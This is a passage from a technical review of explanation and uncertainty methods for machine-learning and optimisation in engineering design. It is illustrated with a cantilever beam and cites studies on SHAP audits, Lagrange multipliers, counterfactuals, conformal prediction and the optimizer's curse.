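An explanation can likewise be faithful to a surrogate and still wrong about the physics. Suppose a surrogate for the beam was trained only on bars with sides between 57 and 59 mm. The curve is almost straight over so short a range, so the surrogate may extend it as a straight line. The explanation would then attribute 2.8 mm of extra deflection to trimming the side to 50 mm, when the true figure is 4.1 mm. Palar and colleagues therefore advise treating such explanations as descriptions of the surrogate, valid only where it is accurate. Running the original simulation a few times, changing only the supposedly important input, would reveal this error.

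### Catching a model that has learned something false

Attributions can be most useful when they look wrong to an expert. *Auditing Machine-Learning Models and Their Training Data with Explainability and First-Principles Verification* (Mahshook and Banerjee, 2026) examines a model that predicts spin Hall conductivity, a measure of how strongly an electric current in a material produces a sideways flow of electron spin. Calculating this property from physics takes around 1,000 core-hours per compound. The model predicts it from the chemical formula alone and was slightly more accurate than two neural networks that also used the crystal structure.

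One of the model's 211 inputs was the fraction of outer electrons in p orbitals, which the researchers included to represent how orbitals mix. SHAP showed that this input raised predictions strongly for platinum compounds but much less for compounds of other heavy elements. Platinum is common among the high-scoring compounds in the data, so the model was apparently using the input partly as a sign of platinum. When Mahshook and Banerjee shuffled the input's values among the platinum compounds, the slope of its effect fell from 3.7 to 0.53. A second model of a very different type had the same bias.

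If this diagnosis was right, the model should underrate good materials that contain no platinum. The researchers tested one such compound, made of mercury, osmium and lead. The model predicted 717 units, while the physics calculation gave 2,703. But one compound is weak evidence, especially since models trained mostly on low values tend to underestimate high ones anyway. The practical effect also seems small, because boosting the scores of platinum-free compounds helped at only one of four thresholds. There, the top 150 included 19 of the 25 good materials instead of 17.

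The same study found a probable error in the training data. For hafnium carbide, the model predicted 695 units, while the published data gave 3.62. A new physics calculation gave 120, so the published value was about 30 times too low and the model's prediction nearly six times too high. The mismatch raised suspicion, but the attributions could not have settled the matter. It took an independent calculation to show that both figures were wrong.

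Kumar's earthquake models show both the value of attributions and their limits. He wrote down four rules that a sensible model should obey:

- It should not predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 m deep.
- Stronger shaking should never lower the predicted risk.
- It should not predict spreading more than 2.5 km from a river or similar drop in the ground when shaking is weak.
- The same should hold on flat ground, a special case of the third rule.

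The most accurate models violated all four. One violation was visible in a plot of SHAP values across many sites, where the contribution of shaking fell sharply between 0.42 and 0.52 g when it should have risen.

The explanation of a single prediction was much less helpful. At one test point the groundwater was 5.65 m deep, but the model predicted with 91% confidence that the ground would spread. SHAP attributed this to distance (+1.67), shaking (+0.61) and slope (+0.52), with groundwater depth last at −0.12. An engineer could easily find that list reasonable, and it was faithful to the model, which gave the depth little weight. But the depth should have overruled everything else. Ranking inputs by influence puts an input that the model gives too little weight at the bottom, where a reader is least likely to look.

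Kumar found the violations with a solver, a program that treats the model as a set of logical conditions and searches the whole range of inputs for a case that breaks a rule. The solver found a violation of the third rule in 0.19 seconds, after a search of 1.6 billion evenly spaced points had found none. That violation would hardly matter in practice because it lay in a strip only 5 m wide, but the 91% prediction would matter.

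Fixing the models was expensive. Kumar retrained them so that chosen inputs could push the prediction in only one direction:

| Model | Accuracy | Rules obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 82.5% | 0 of 4 |
| Decision trees, three inputs restricted | 69.3% | 1 of 4 |
| Additive model | 80.1% | 0 of 4 |
| Additive model, shaking restricted | 70.5% | 1 of 4 |
| Additive model, all inputs restricted | 67.2% | 3 of 4 |

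Since 58% of the sites did not spread, a model that always predicted "no" would be 58% accurate. The model that followed the physical rules most closely did not score much higher. The size of the drop in accuracy suggests that the unphysical patterns carried some real information about Christchurch, perhaps because the strength of shaking partly indicated where a site was and what soil lay beneath it. Such patterns could fail in another city. Kumar's thresholds are also specific to Christchurch, so an engineer elsewhere would need to set new ones.

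An additive model allows a less drastic fix because an engineer can redraw a curve that looks wrong. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) reports that such edits lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The loss came from false alarms, which rose from 6.9% to 12.2% of test sites, while missed cases fell slightly, from 13.2% to 12.8%. Whether the edits are worthwhile depends on the consequences of a false alarm and on whether the edited model does better in the next earthquake, which the Christchurch data can't show.

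### Turning attributions into design advice

An engineer can act on an attribution more easily if it refers to something she controls, such as the length of a weld. iAssist, a tool for designing sheet-metal parts, uses criteria of this kind, including the thickness of the metal, the waste from laser cutting, the length of the welds and the number of parts. It extracts features from a computer model of the part, looks for ways to reduce waste and effort, gives reasons for its suggestions, and recommends a relevant lesson from a library of 116.

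Doellken, Liewerenz and colleagues (2026), in *iAssist*, compared 510 designs from three studies in Germany and China, and rated each one on sustainability:

| Support | Designs | Accepted without changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 5% |
| Training content | 86 | 24% |
| iAssist | 385 | 51% |

The large difference is not evidence that explanations caused the improvement, because iAssist combined automatic assessment, reasons and tailored lessons, and no group used the tool without the reasons. The groups were very unequal in size, with only two accepted designs in the group without support. They also came from separate studies in which participants chose what to design, so the people and the tasks may have differed. TRUMPF, which makes sheet-metal machinery, funded the project.

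The ratings did not cover mechanical function or whether a workshop could make the part. A designer who removed a weld because the tool flagged weld length could therefore have earned a better rating for a part that was no longer strong enough.

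## Why this design and not another?

Attributions show which inputs influenced a prediction. An engineer reviewing the beam also wants to know why the bar is 58.1 mm thick and not 50, and why it is aluminium and not steel. An optimiser can often provide the reasons, because it chose the bar by comparing designs under stated limits. The limits that stopped its search are also requirements the bar has to meet, so explaining how the optimiser chose the bar is nearly the same as justifying the design. The engineer can also work out such reasons for a design that came from a language model or a colleague, since they depend on the design and its requirements, not on the method that produced it.

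### The limit that sets the size

A bar gets lighter as it gets thinner, so a search for the lightest bar keeps thinning it until some requirement stops it. A requirement that the design meets exactly, with no margin, is an *active constraint*. For the aluminium bar:

| Requirement | Limit | Value in this design | Thinnest side this limit alone allows | Mass at that side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinking of the tip | 5 mm | 5.0 mm | 58.1 mm | 9.13 kg |
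| Stress | 100 MPa | 30.5 MPa | 39.1 mm | 4.14 kg |

The deflection limit is active and the stress limit is not. A stronger alloy of equal stiffness and density would therefore save no mass, while one that was 10% stiffer at the same density would save 0.42 kg. Knowing this, the engineer who trimmed the bar to 50 mm and checked only the stress would have checked the deflection instead. Because the deflection limit is active, rounding the size down could violate it, a risk the next section covers.

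### What each requirement costs

At the bar's present size, increasing its side adds 0.314 kg and reduces tip deflection by 0.344 mm per millimetre. Dividing the added mass by the reduction in deflection gives 0.91 kg per millimetre of deflection avoided. This figure is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, which economists call a shadow price.

In general, suppose the aim is to make *f*(*x*) as small as possible while keeping *g*(*x*) at or below a limit *b*. The two can be combined into one expression:

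*f*(*x*) + *λ*[*g*(*x*) − *b*]

Here *λ* acts as a charge for each unit by which the design exceeds the limit. At the best design, with the right charge, no small change in *x* lowers the total, so the slope is zero:

*f*′(*x*) + *λg*′(*x*) = 0, which gives *λ* = −*f*′(*x*)/*g*′(*x*)

For the beam, *f* is the mass, *g* is the deflection and *x* is the side. The multiplier is the mass divided by twice the deflection, or 9.13/(2 × 5) = 0.91 kg per millimetre. A problem with several constraints has a multiplier for each. Any constraint with room to spare, such as the stress limit here, has a multiplier of zero.

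The multiplier is a slope, so it is accurate only for small changes. It predicts a saving of 0.91 kg if the client allows 6 mm instead of 5, and the exact saving is 0.80 kg. For 10 mm it predicts 4.56 kg, but the exact saving is 2.67 kg. The lightest aluminium bar for each of several limits is:

| Deflection limit | Side | Mass | Saving per extra millimetre allowed | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
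| 2 mm | 73.1 mm | 14.43 kg | 3.61 kg | 15 MPa |
| 5 mm | 58.1 mm | 9.13 kg | 0.91 kg | 31 MPa |
| 10 mm | 48.9 mm | 6.45 kg | 0.32 kg | 51 MPa |
| 20 mm | 41.1 mm | 4.56 kg | 0.11 kg | 86 MPa |
| 30 mm | 39.1 mm | 4.14 kg | 0 | 100 MPa |

These bars all lie on the Pareto front between mass and deflection, and the multiplier is the slope of the front at each bar. Once the deflection limit exceeds 24.3 mm, stress determines the bar's size, so loosening the limit further saves no mass.

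The table also shows that 9.13 kg is the lightest mass only for a limit of 5 mm. That limit came from a conventional ratio, the length divided by 200. If nobody would notice an extra millimetre, the engineer now has a reason to ask the client whether 6 mm is acceptable and a figure to quote.

### When the price misleads

Using multipliers assumes that a design can change smoothly, but many designs can't. Suppose the supplier sells aluminium bars only in 5 mm steps of thickness. The lightest bar that passes is then 60 mm thick and weighs 9.72 kg. Relaxing the sag limit from 5 mm to 6 mm saves nothing, because the 55 mm bar sags by 6.24 mm. A limit of 6.25 mm would allow that bar and save 1.55 kg.

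*pyoptexplain* (Fellahi, 2026) describes a software library that reports active constraints, margins and multipliers. In one example, five tasks have to be assigned to three production lines at the lowest cost, which is 43. Line A uses only three of its six units of capacity, so its limit isn't active. Yet one more unit would let line A take a second task and cut the cost to 41. An engineer who looked only at active constraints would have missed this saving.

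An all-or-nothing choice like this has no multiplier. Most of the solvers Fellahi tried returned an error or no value for it, but one returned zero, which a reader could take to mean that extra capacity is worthless. The library does not report a multiplier and instead lets the user change or remove a limit and solve the problem again.

Multipliers can also be ambiguous in problems that change smoothly. On a standard test problem, three solvers found the same best value but returned different multipliers. For one constraint, two gave −2.27 and the third gave zero. This can happen when more limits are active at the optimum than are needed to determine the design. If the beam's stress limit were exactly 30.5 MPa, for example, it and the other limit would both require a 58.1 mm side. Relaxing only one would not allow a smaller side, and software could assign the nonzero multiplier to either.

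### Why not steel?

A *contrastive explanation* says why the system chose this option and not a particular alternative. For the beam, the most useful alternatives are those that come close and those a reader is likely to ask about:

| Alternative | Mass | Tip sinks by | Stress | Reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, 50 mm | 6.75 kg | 9.1 mm | 48 MPa | Too flexible |
| Aluminium, 60 mm | 9.72 kg | 4.4 mm | 28 MPa | 0.59 kg heavier |
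| Steel, 44.2 mm | 15.3 kg | 5.0 mm | 70 MPa | 6.2 kg heavier |
| Steel, 34.1 mm | 9.13 kg | 14.1 mm | 151 MPa | Fails both limits |

The reason steel loses is clear from the formula for the lightest bar that meets a deflection limit *δ*:

mass = *ρ*√(4*FL*⁵/(*Eδ*))

The material affects the mass only through its density *ρ* divided by the square root of its stiffness *E*. That ratio is 323 for aluminium (2,700/√70) and 542 for steel (7,850/√210). Steel is three times as stiff, but mass falls only with the square root of stiffness, and steel is 2.9 times as dense, so using it would make the mass 68% higher.

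Many engineers would prefer the 60 mm aluminium bar. It is only 6% heavier than the recommended one, it has some margin, and a supplier may have it in stock. The optimiser was minimising only mass, so it rejected this bar.

Software can answer "why not?" questions. It adds the user's alternative, such as "steel, and no heavier than 9.13 kg", to the requirements, finds that no design can meet them all, and looks for a smallest set of requirements that conflict. Some commercial solvers include this search. *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2025) uses constraint reasoning to answer users' questions about a broad class of optimisation problems, those with linear formulas and some whole-number choices.

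The smallest conflict may not be the only one. A steel bar of 9.13 kg exceeds both the deflection limit and the stress limit, so either is a correct reason for ruling it out. If the tool reports only the stress limit, the engineer might order a stronger steel and find that the bar still has to weigh 15.3 kg to meet the deflection limit.

*Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) combines constraint reasoning with a language model that puts the explanation into words. Language models tend to give incorrect explanations when they have to work out the reasons themselves, so this method finds the reasons by constraint reasoning and passes them to the model as a graph. On two scheduling problems, it usually produced explanations in real time. A reviewer can check the wording against the graph, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't provide.

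### What would have to change?

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change that would have led to a different answer. If the load on the beam rose to 1,200 N, the answer would be a 60.9 mm aluminium bar weighing 10.0 kg. In fact, no change to the load, the length or the deflection limit would make steel the lighter choice. Two other changes would lead to steel:

- The bar has to fit a slot narrower than 58.1 mm. Aluminium is then impossible, and steel works down to 44.2 mm.
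- The client wants the cheapest bar, not the lightest, and steel costs less than 60% as much per kilogram as aluminium.

An engineer who knows about the slot, or about the budget, can see at once that the recommendation is wrong for her job.

Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization*, distinguish this from ordinary sensitivity analysis, which finds how far a number can move before the answer changes. A counterfactual starts from the answer somebody wants and works back to the numbers. They define three kinds:

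- *Weak*: after the change, at least one of the best designs has the wanted property.
- *Strong*: after the change, all of the best designs have it.
- *Relative*: after the change, some design with the property is feasible and meets a set target, even if it isn't the best.

If steel cost exactly 60% as much as aluminium, the two bars would tie on material cost. That price is a weak counterfactual for steel, and any lower price is a strong one. An engineer who acted on a weak counterfactual could rerun the optimiser and still get aluminium. A relative counterfactual may be more practical. If she would accept a 13 kg steel bar, the client only needs to relax the deflection limit to about 7 mm.

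Kurtz and colleagues could calculate relative counterfactuals about as quickly as they could solve the original problem, but weak and strong ones appear intractable for problems of realistic size. Counterfactuals are even harder to find when the choices must be whole numbers. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues, 2025) proved that finding one probably remains hard even with a solver that answers the original problem instantly. Its methods found the smallest change for problems with up to 40 items, but this could take a few hours. *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization* (2026) instead uses decision trees as fast stand-ins for the optimiser.

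For many engineering problems, trying a few likely changes and solving again may be enough. Kurtz and colleagues recommend using such what-if tests alongside counterfactuals because the tests are usually much easier to compute.

### Trading one objective for another

An engineer can read the beam's trade-off from a table, but not a trade-off among five objectives. In many interactive tools, she therefore enters a reference point, which is the value she would like for each objective, and the tool returns a design on the Pareto front that reflects it. If she dislikes the design, she has to guess which of those values to change.

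A method called R-XIMO suggests which wish to relax. It treats the optimiser as a black box and uses SHAP values to estimate how much each wish raised or lowered each objective in the result. The user names the objective she wants to improve. R-XIMO finds the wish that harmed it most, then suggests asking for more of the objective she named and less of what that wish asked for. In a river-pollution example, an analyst wanted cleaner water in a city, and the method suggested accepting a lower return on investment at a fishery upstream.

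Its developers tested the suggestions in tens of thousands of simulated rounds on the river problem and a car-crash problem. The chosen objective improved in roughly 70% to 80% of rounds when the simulated user followed the suggestion. But it improved about as often when the user asked for more of that objective without giving up anything on the others. The advantage of following the full suggestion was that the improvement was larger on average, though also more variable.

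The only outside user was a forestry expert who balanced timber income, stored carbon and wildlife habitat. He liked the suggestions and thought they saved him some rounds, but he ignored the explanations because they were too long.

*ParetoChat* (2026) has a language model operate a reference-point tool on the user's behalf. The tool returns each candidate design's objective values but no reasons, so any explanation the model gives of a trade-off is its own inference from those values.

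### Rules that good designs share

Deb and Srinivasan (2006), in *Innovization*, look for what many optimal designs have in common. They argue that a designer learns little from a single optimum and that sensitivity analysis describes only the designs near it. They find the best design for each objective separately, use a genetic algorithm to find the Pareto front between the objectives, refine a spread of designs from that front, check the front with a second method, and then search the results for patterns.

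One of their examples is a coil spring designed to use little material and keep stress low. The optimiser could choose from 42 wire diameters, but only five appeared on the front. Every optimal spring also had the same stiffness, 560 pounds per inch. The spring had to compress by at least 1.25 inches as the load rose from 300 to 1,000 pounds, and every optimal spring compressed by exactly that minimum, which gives a stiffness of 700/1.25, or 560. When Deb and Srinivasan doubled the required movement, the stiffness halved to 280. A designer who knows this rule can predict the stiffness of the next spring without running the optimiser.

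They also optimised a welded beam for cost and deflection, and found a pattern that an explanation of a single design could not have shown. The limit on shear stress was active in every optimal design, but the limit on bending stress was active only in the cheapest. A material that resists shear better would therefore improve the whole range, while one stronger in bending would help only a buyer who wanted the lowest cost.

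However, good designs can share a pattern that does not explain why they are good. For every bar in the earlier table of deflection limits, the mass squared times the actual deflection is about 417. This follows from the formulas and is true of any solid square aluminium bar of that length under that load, including bars that fail. Before treating a pattern as a design rule, an engineer should check that poor designs break it.

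Deb and Srinivasan found their rules mainly by studying plots. Later versions automate this. *An Interactive Knowledge-based Multi-objective Evolutionary Algorithm Framework for Practical Optimization Problems* (2022) describes how some also feed the rules back into the search. In XLEMOO, Misitano, one of R-XIMO's developers, combines such a search with readable rules about the design variables. DESDEO's *How to use the XLEMOO method as an interactive optimization method* demonstrates it on a car, where the variables are the thicknesses of five reinforced members and the objectives are mass, passenger acceleration and damage to the footwell.

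### Explaining an organic shape

The bone-like brackets described earlier are harder to explain because they have no single dimension to ask about. Topology optimisation is a common way of producing such shapes. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) describes it as distributing a limited amount of material within a space to get the best performance, usually the greatest stiffness. The software divides the space into small elements and calculates how much material to put in each.

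The limit on total material has a multiplier, and this gives a reason for every element. If *C* is the structure's flexibility, *ρₑ* the fraction of an element that is filled and *vₑ* its volume, then every partly filled element at the optimum satisfies

−∂*C*/∂*ρₑ* = *λvₑ*

The left side is the benefit of adding material to that element, and the right side is the benefit needed to justify using the material. The benefit meets or exceeds this threshold in full elements and does not exceed it in empty ones. An engineer who asks why a corner is empty can therefore learn that metal there would stiffen the part less than it does where it is now.

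This explains why the software did not move a little metal, but not why it produced this shape rather than a completely different one. In *TO-Agents* (2026), AI agents adjust a topology optimiser to suit a designer's taste. One agent alternated between two optimisation algorithms, which can produce substantially different shapes. Both shapes could satisfy the condition above. To choose between them, an engineer has to compare their performance and other relevant factors, such as ease of manufacture.

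Another agent in the same study reasoned that halving the material's stiffness would double the flexibility figures but leave the shape unchanged, whereas changing Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material narrows when stretched, would alter the shape. The beam is different because its deflection limit is a fixed number of millimetres, so a less stiff metal needs a thicker bar. So whether stiffness is a reason for a design depends on how the problem is posed.

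### Requirements that are missing or wrong

These methods all take the list of requirements as given. *MCD* (Regenwetter, Abu Obaideh and Ahmed, 2023) shows what can happen when the list is too short. Its tool starts from an existing design and searches for modified versions that meet a target. It prefers versions that change few features, change them only slightly, and stay close to real designs in its data. The last preference matters because designs close to existing, proven ones are more likely to be feasible, and predictions become unreliable far from the data.

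They gave the tool a steel bicycle frame with a mass of 4.26 kg and a safety factor of 1.24, and asked for one under 3 kg. A safety factor below 1 means that the frame should fail under the test load. The tool judged each frame with a model trained on simulations of 4,500 frames, and they averaged three of its suggestions for each request:

| Request | Average mass | Average safety factor | Material |
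|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 kg | 2.0 kg | 0.52 | Steel |
| Under 3 kg, safety factor at least 1.5 | 2.3 kg | 1.8 | Aluminium or titanium |
| The same, and keep the frame steel | 2.7 kg | 1.9 | Steel |

In the first row, the explanation "this frame meets your limit of 3 kg with few changes" would be correct, but the design would be dangerous. The second request fixed the strength but led to materials that would probably cost much more, because nobody had mentioned cost. Each result revealed a requirement that the designers had in mind but had not written down. The figures are a model's predictions, so a frame from the third row would still need its own simulation.

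The problem can also change after the engineer has stated it. Some agents in *TO-Agents* went beyond the optimiser's settings and considered moving the loads and supports to get closer to the shape the designer wanted. If a part's loads are in the wrong place, its active constraints and multipliers can still be correct and look just as convincing, so the engineer needs to see the problem the software finally solved.

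A specification can also contain an unnecessary requirement. The beam has to be solid, and no multiplier shows how much weight this adds, because "solid" isn't a number that can be changed slightly. An aluminium square tube 80 mm across with 4 mm walls would sink by 4.1 mm, with a stress of 34 MPa, and weigh 3.28 kg, about a third as much as the recommended bar. The client may have a good reason to want a solid bar, such as a narrow slot or bolts that would crush a thin wall. To find out how much weight the requirement adds, the engineer has to remove it and solve the problem again.

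## How uncertain is the recommendation?

The recommended aluminium bar sinks by the full 5 mm allowed, so it passes only if the load, the metal and the workshop's cutting all match the specification, which they never do exactly. Even rounding the exact side of 58.14 mm to the stated 58.1 mm breaks the limit, because the bar then sinks by 5.01 mm. The load is a much bigger worry, because the tool treated a rough figure as exact.

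### The beam's chance of exceeding its limit

Take the realistic scatter from the earlier example: 10% in the load, 3% in the stiffness, 1% in the side and 0.5% in the length. In the deflection, these become 10%, 3%, 4% and 1.5%. Independent scatter combines as the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(10² + 3² + 4² + 1.5²) ≈ 11.3%

A bar designed to sink by 5 mm will therefore sink by between 4.4 and 5.6 mm about two times in three, and it will exceed the limit about half the time. To be roughly 95% sure of staying within 5 mm, the engineer has to aim for 4.2 mm, which puts the limit 1.645 standard deviations above the expected value. These figures assume that the deflection follows a bell curve:

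| Side | Mass | Expected deflection | Chance of exceeding 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58.14 mm (recommended) | 9.13 kg | 5.00 mm | 50% |
| 60 mm (stock size) | 9.72 kg | 4.41 mm | 12% |
| 60.67 mm | 9.94 kg | 4.22 mm | 5% |
| 61.63 mm | 10.26 kg | 3.96 mm | 1% |

Going from an even chance to a 95% chance requires a side of about 60.7 mm and adds 0.81 kg. The one-line answer left out this choice, which depends on information that the engineer has and the tool lacks. If the tip sinks by 5.4 mm under a heavy visitor and nobody notices, the lightest bar may be fine. If the tip would then touch a machine, even a 1% chance of that may be too high. She also needs to know whether 1,000 N is a typical load or the heaviest that anyone expects. If it is the heaviest, the specification already contains a margin, and adding another would waste metal.

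Because the load causes most of the variation, learning more about it may be cheaper than thickening the bar. If she can reduce the load's scatter from 10% to 3%, the bar needs a side of only 59.5 mm for 95% assurance. It would then weigh 9.57 kg, which is 0.37 kg less than with 10% scatter.

### Scatter in the world and ignorance in the model

The table covers only random physical variation, which statisticians call *aleatory* uncertainty, and assumes that the deflection formula is right. A surrogate model might be wrong about the bar, and this uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, is called *epistemic*.

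Scatter and surrogate error have different consequences. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 bars to the 95% design. Scatter alone will put about 50 of them over the limit. If the surrogate also underestimated the deflection by 5%, every bar will sink further than expected, and about 125 will exceed the limit. A few careful tests under a known load would reveal the surrogate's error, but more testing would not reduce the variation in visitors' weight.

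Whether uncertainty counts as ignorance or natural variation depends partly on what the engineer can find out. A machine that will sit on the beam for twenty years has one fixed weight, so any uncertainty about it is ignorance, which weighing the machine would remove. If a tool combines both kinds of uncertainty into a single "±12%", the engineer can't tell whether to run another simulation, weigh the machine or buy a thicker bar.

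### Gaussian processes and ensembles

A Gaussian process, the kind of model behind BOxCrete, estimates its own ignorance from the distance between a new design and the designs it has data for. It assumes that similar designs give similar results. For noise-free simulations, the variance of its prediction for a new design *x* is

*σ*²(*x*) = *k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**k**

Here *k*(*x*, *x*) is the variance before any simulations, **k** lists the assumed covariances between the new design and each simulated one, and **K** holds the covariances among the simulated designs. If there is only one simulation and its result has a correlation of *r* with the new design's, the uncertainty, measured as a standard deviation, shrinks to √(1 − *r*²) of its starting value. That is 44% if the simulated design is a close neighbour with *r* = 0.9, but 87% if it is farther away with *r* = 0.5.

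The Gaussian process assumes that similar designs perform similarly, and its uncertainty estimate can be wrong when they don't. If a thin wall suddenly starts to buckle at a thickness between two simulated ones, the process may still fit a smooth curve through the gap, with a narrow uncertainty band.

An ensemble is a group of models, often neural networks, that engineers train on the same data from different random starting points. The models tend to agree where data is plentiful, so a wide spread in their predictions is a sign that the predictions may be unreliable. But because the models share their training data, they can all make the same mistake. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) notes that ensembles have no formal guarantees, and that it is unclear how far to trust a Gaussian process's variance. An engineer could train another model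 to predict the surrogate's errors, but *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that she would have no guarantee that those estimates were right either.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from errors that the surrogate has actually made. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Set aside *m* simulated designs and train the surrogate on the rest.
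2. Predict the result for each design set aside, and record the size of the error.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate *α*, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and find the one in position (1 − *α*)(*m* + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new design, report the surrogate's prediction plus or minus that error.

Suppose an engineer sets aside 99 bars and wants a 95% interval. She takes the 95th smallest error, say 0.3 mm. If the surrogate predicts that a new bar will sink by 4.4 mm, the interval runs from 4.1 to 4.7 mm.

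When the new design comes from the same source as those set aside, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the ranking. This gives the guarantee

1 − *α* ≤ P(true value lies in the interval) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*m* + 1)

where the upper bound assumes that no two errors are equal. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes the upper bound as a guarantee that the intervals are not needlessly wide. In the example, the interval will contain the true value between 95% and 96% of the time. This works for any surrogate, although a poor one will have wide intervals. It also works for any amount of data, within limits. With fewer than 19 designs set aside, step 3 asks for a position beyond the end of the list, and the method can't produce a 95% interval.

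The guarantee holds on average over many designs, not for each one. If a tenth of the designs are unusual, the intervals could contain the true value for every ordinary design but only half of the unusual ones, and coverage would still be 95%. Dividing each error by the surrogate's uncertainty estimate before sorting can help, because the intervals then widen where that estimate is larger.

A more serious problem arises when an optimiser chooses the new design. The guarantee requires the new design and the set-aside designs to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had all been drawn from the same pool. But an optimiser picks its design because the surrogate predicts a good result for it, often in a region with little data. Fannjiang and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift*. *Surrogate Assisted Pedestrian Protection Design via a Foundation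 Model Orchestrated Workflow* (2026) combines a surrogate that has 95% conformal intervals with an evolutionary search that uses it to assess thousands of candidate car designs. Designers can sensibly use the intervals to spot candidates near a safety limit that need a full simulation. But the 95% may not hold for the designs the search chooses, because they may be unlike those in the calibration data.

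*Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) compared the coverage of prediction intervals on randomly chosen designs and on designs chosen by the optimiser. Ordinary Bayesian intervals had reasonable coverage on the random designs, but their coverage varied wildly on the optimiser's choices. A modified conformal method stayed close to its target coverage on both.

Fannjiang and colleagues correct for the shift by giving each calibration design a weight based on the ratio

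*v*(*x*) = (chance that the optimiser proposes *x*) / (chance that *x* appears in the training data)

The weighting makes errors count for more on the kinds of design that the optimiser favours. Changing the search algorithm therefore changes the interval, even if the model and its data stay the same. The correction requires knowing how likely the algorithm was to propose each design, and it can't help in regions that the training data had no chance of covering. Fannjiang and colleagues demonstrated the method on proteins, not on machine parts. *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces* (2026) uses conformal sets within the optimisation to look for designs that perform well across the range of plausible predictions.

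### Why optimisers find a surrogate's mistakes

Suppose 1,000 different bars would all sink by exactly 5 mm, and a surrogate predicts their deflections with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.3 mm. The surrogate is right on average, but an optimiser looking for the stiffest bar will choose the one with the lowest predicted deflection, about 4.03 mm. The apparent improvement of 0.97 mm is entirely error.

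*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the expected overestimate as *σm*_N when *N* candidates are equally good. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors and *m*_N is the expected largest value among *N* draws from a standard bell curve: about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. The overestimate therefore grows as the search covers more candidates. A design with a perfectly accurate prediction is also at a disadvantage. Against nine equally good rivals with noisy predictions, it ranks first only if the surrogate underrates all nine, which happens about once in 500 searches.

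Real designs differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If 70% of the variance in the predictions reflects true differences and 30% is error, the engineer should expect the winner's true lead over the average design to be about 70% of the predicted lead. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the name "optimizer's curse" to Smith and Winkler (2006).

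The simple calculation also assumes that errors are equally large everywhere, but they tend to be largest at the edges of the design space, where optimisers often end up. In *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, Yeh (2026) trained surrogates on 48 simulated designs for a power module, a stack of copper, ceramic and silicon that switches current in electric vehicles. Yeh then used two algorithms to search for designs with little warping, low stress in the ceramic and low strain in the solder. In 69% of one algorithm's best designs and 82% of the other's, at least one layer was close to the minimum or maximum thickness allowed.

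Full simulations confirmed the predicted warping to within 1.1%. But for the designs the algorithms chose for the lowest stress, the surrogate had underestimated the stress by 26%. When Yeh added the newly simulated designs to the training data and repeated the search, the error fell to about 10%, and another round hardly reduced it. Among the designs the search found, the lowest stress confirmed by simulation was 12.9 MPa. One of the original 60 designs in the database had a stress of 10.6 MPa, so the search did not produce the improvement the surrogate had predicted.

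The stress surrogate's performance on test designs had been a warning, because it explained only about 31% of the variation, compared with 99% for warping. The exact size of the stress error is doubtful, though, because a finer simulation mesh changed the stress by up to 16% in either direction, and Yeh calls the stress results indicative.

A model can score well on tests and still have this problem. *HFORD* (2026) describes an "optimization illusion" in the design of tiny inductors for chips. A surrogate that is accurate on held-out data predicts that a design meets its target, but the full simulation shows that the design misses it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) proves, for a deliberately simple case, that even an accurate and calibrated model can predict nearly the best possible result for an option that achieves nothing.

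Simulating during the search works better than simulating only at the end. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *WingBench*, had several algorithms design aircraft wings with 38 shape variables. A surrogate scored a wing in about a second, while a full flow simulation took around 30 processor-core hours and often failed to return a result. Each search could run 32 simulations and then had to recommend one wing:

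| How the search used simulation results | Usable recommendation, low load | Normal load | High load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all until the surrogate search had finished | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| To reorder a fixed list of candidates | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| To change what it proposed next | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

"Usable" means that the simulation produced a valid score, so a wing that failed might still fly. At normal and high loads, the wings that got a score were slightly better in the first two rows than in the third. A vendor who reported only the average quality of usable designs would therefore make the less reliable methods look best.

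### Steering a search by its uncertainty

In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search does better when it takes into account where its surrogate is unreliable. They designed frequency-selective surfaces, sheets with a repeated metal pattern that passes some radio frequencies and blocks others. Each pattern was a symmetrical grid of 18 by 18 pixels, which allows about 35 trillion designs. They trained a neural network on simulations of 10,000 random patterns, a dataset that took about two months to produce.

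Xue and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much a prediction breaks a law of physics. The network predicts the transmitted wave *T* and the reflected wave *R*, both complex numbers. Because the electromagnetic field must be continuous across the surface, the real part of *T* has to equal 1 plus the real part of *R*, and their imaginary parts have to be equal. The uncertainty measure adds up the violations of these two conditions. It requires only one network, whereas the ensemble they used for comparison had ten. On test designs, this measure and the ensemble's tracked the network's actual errors about equally well, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75.

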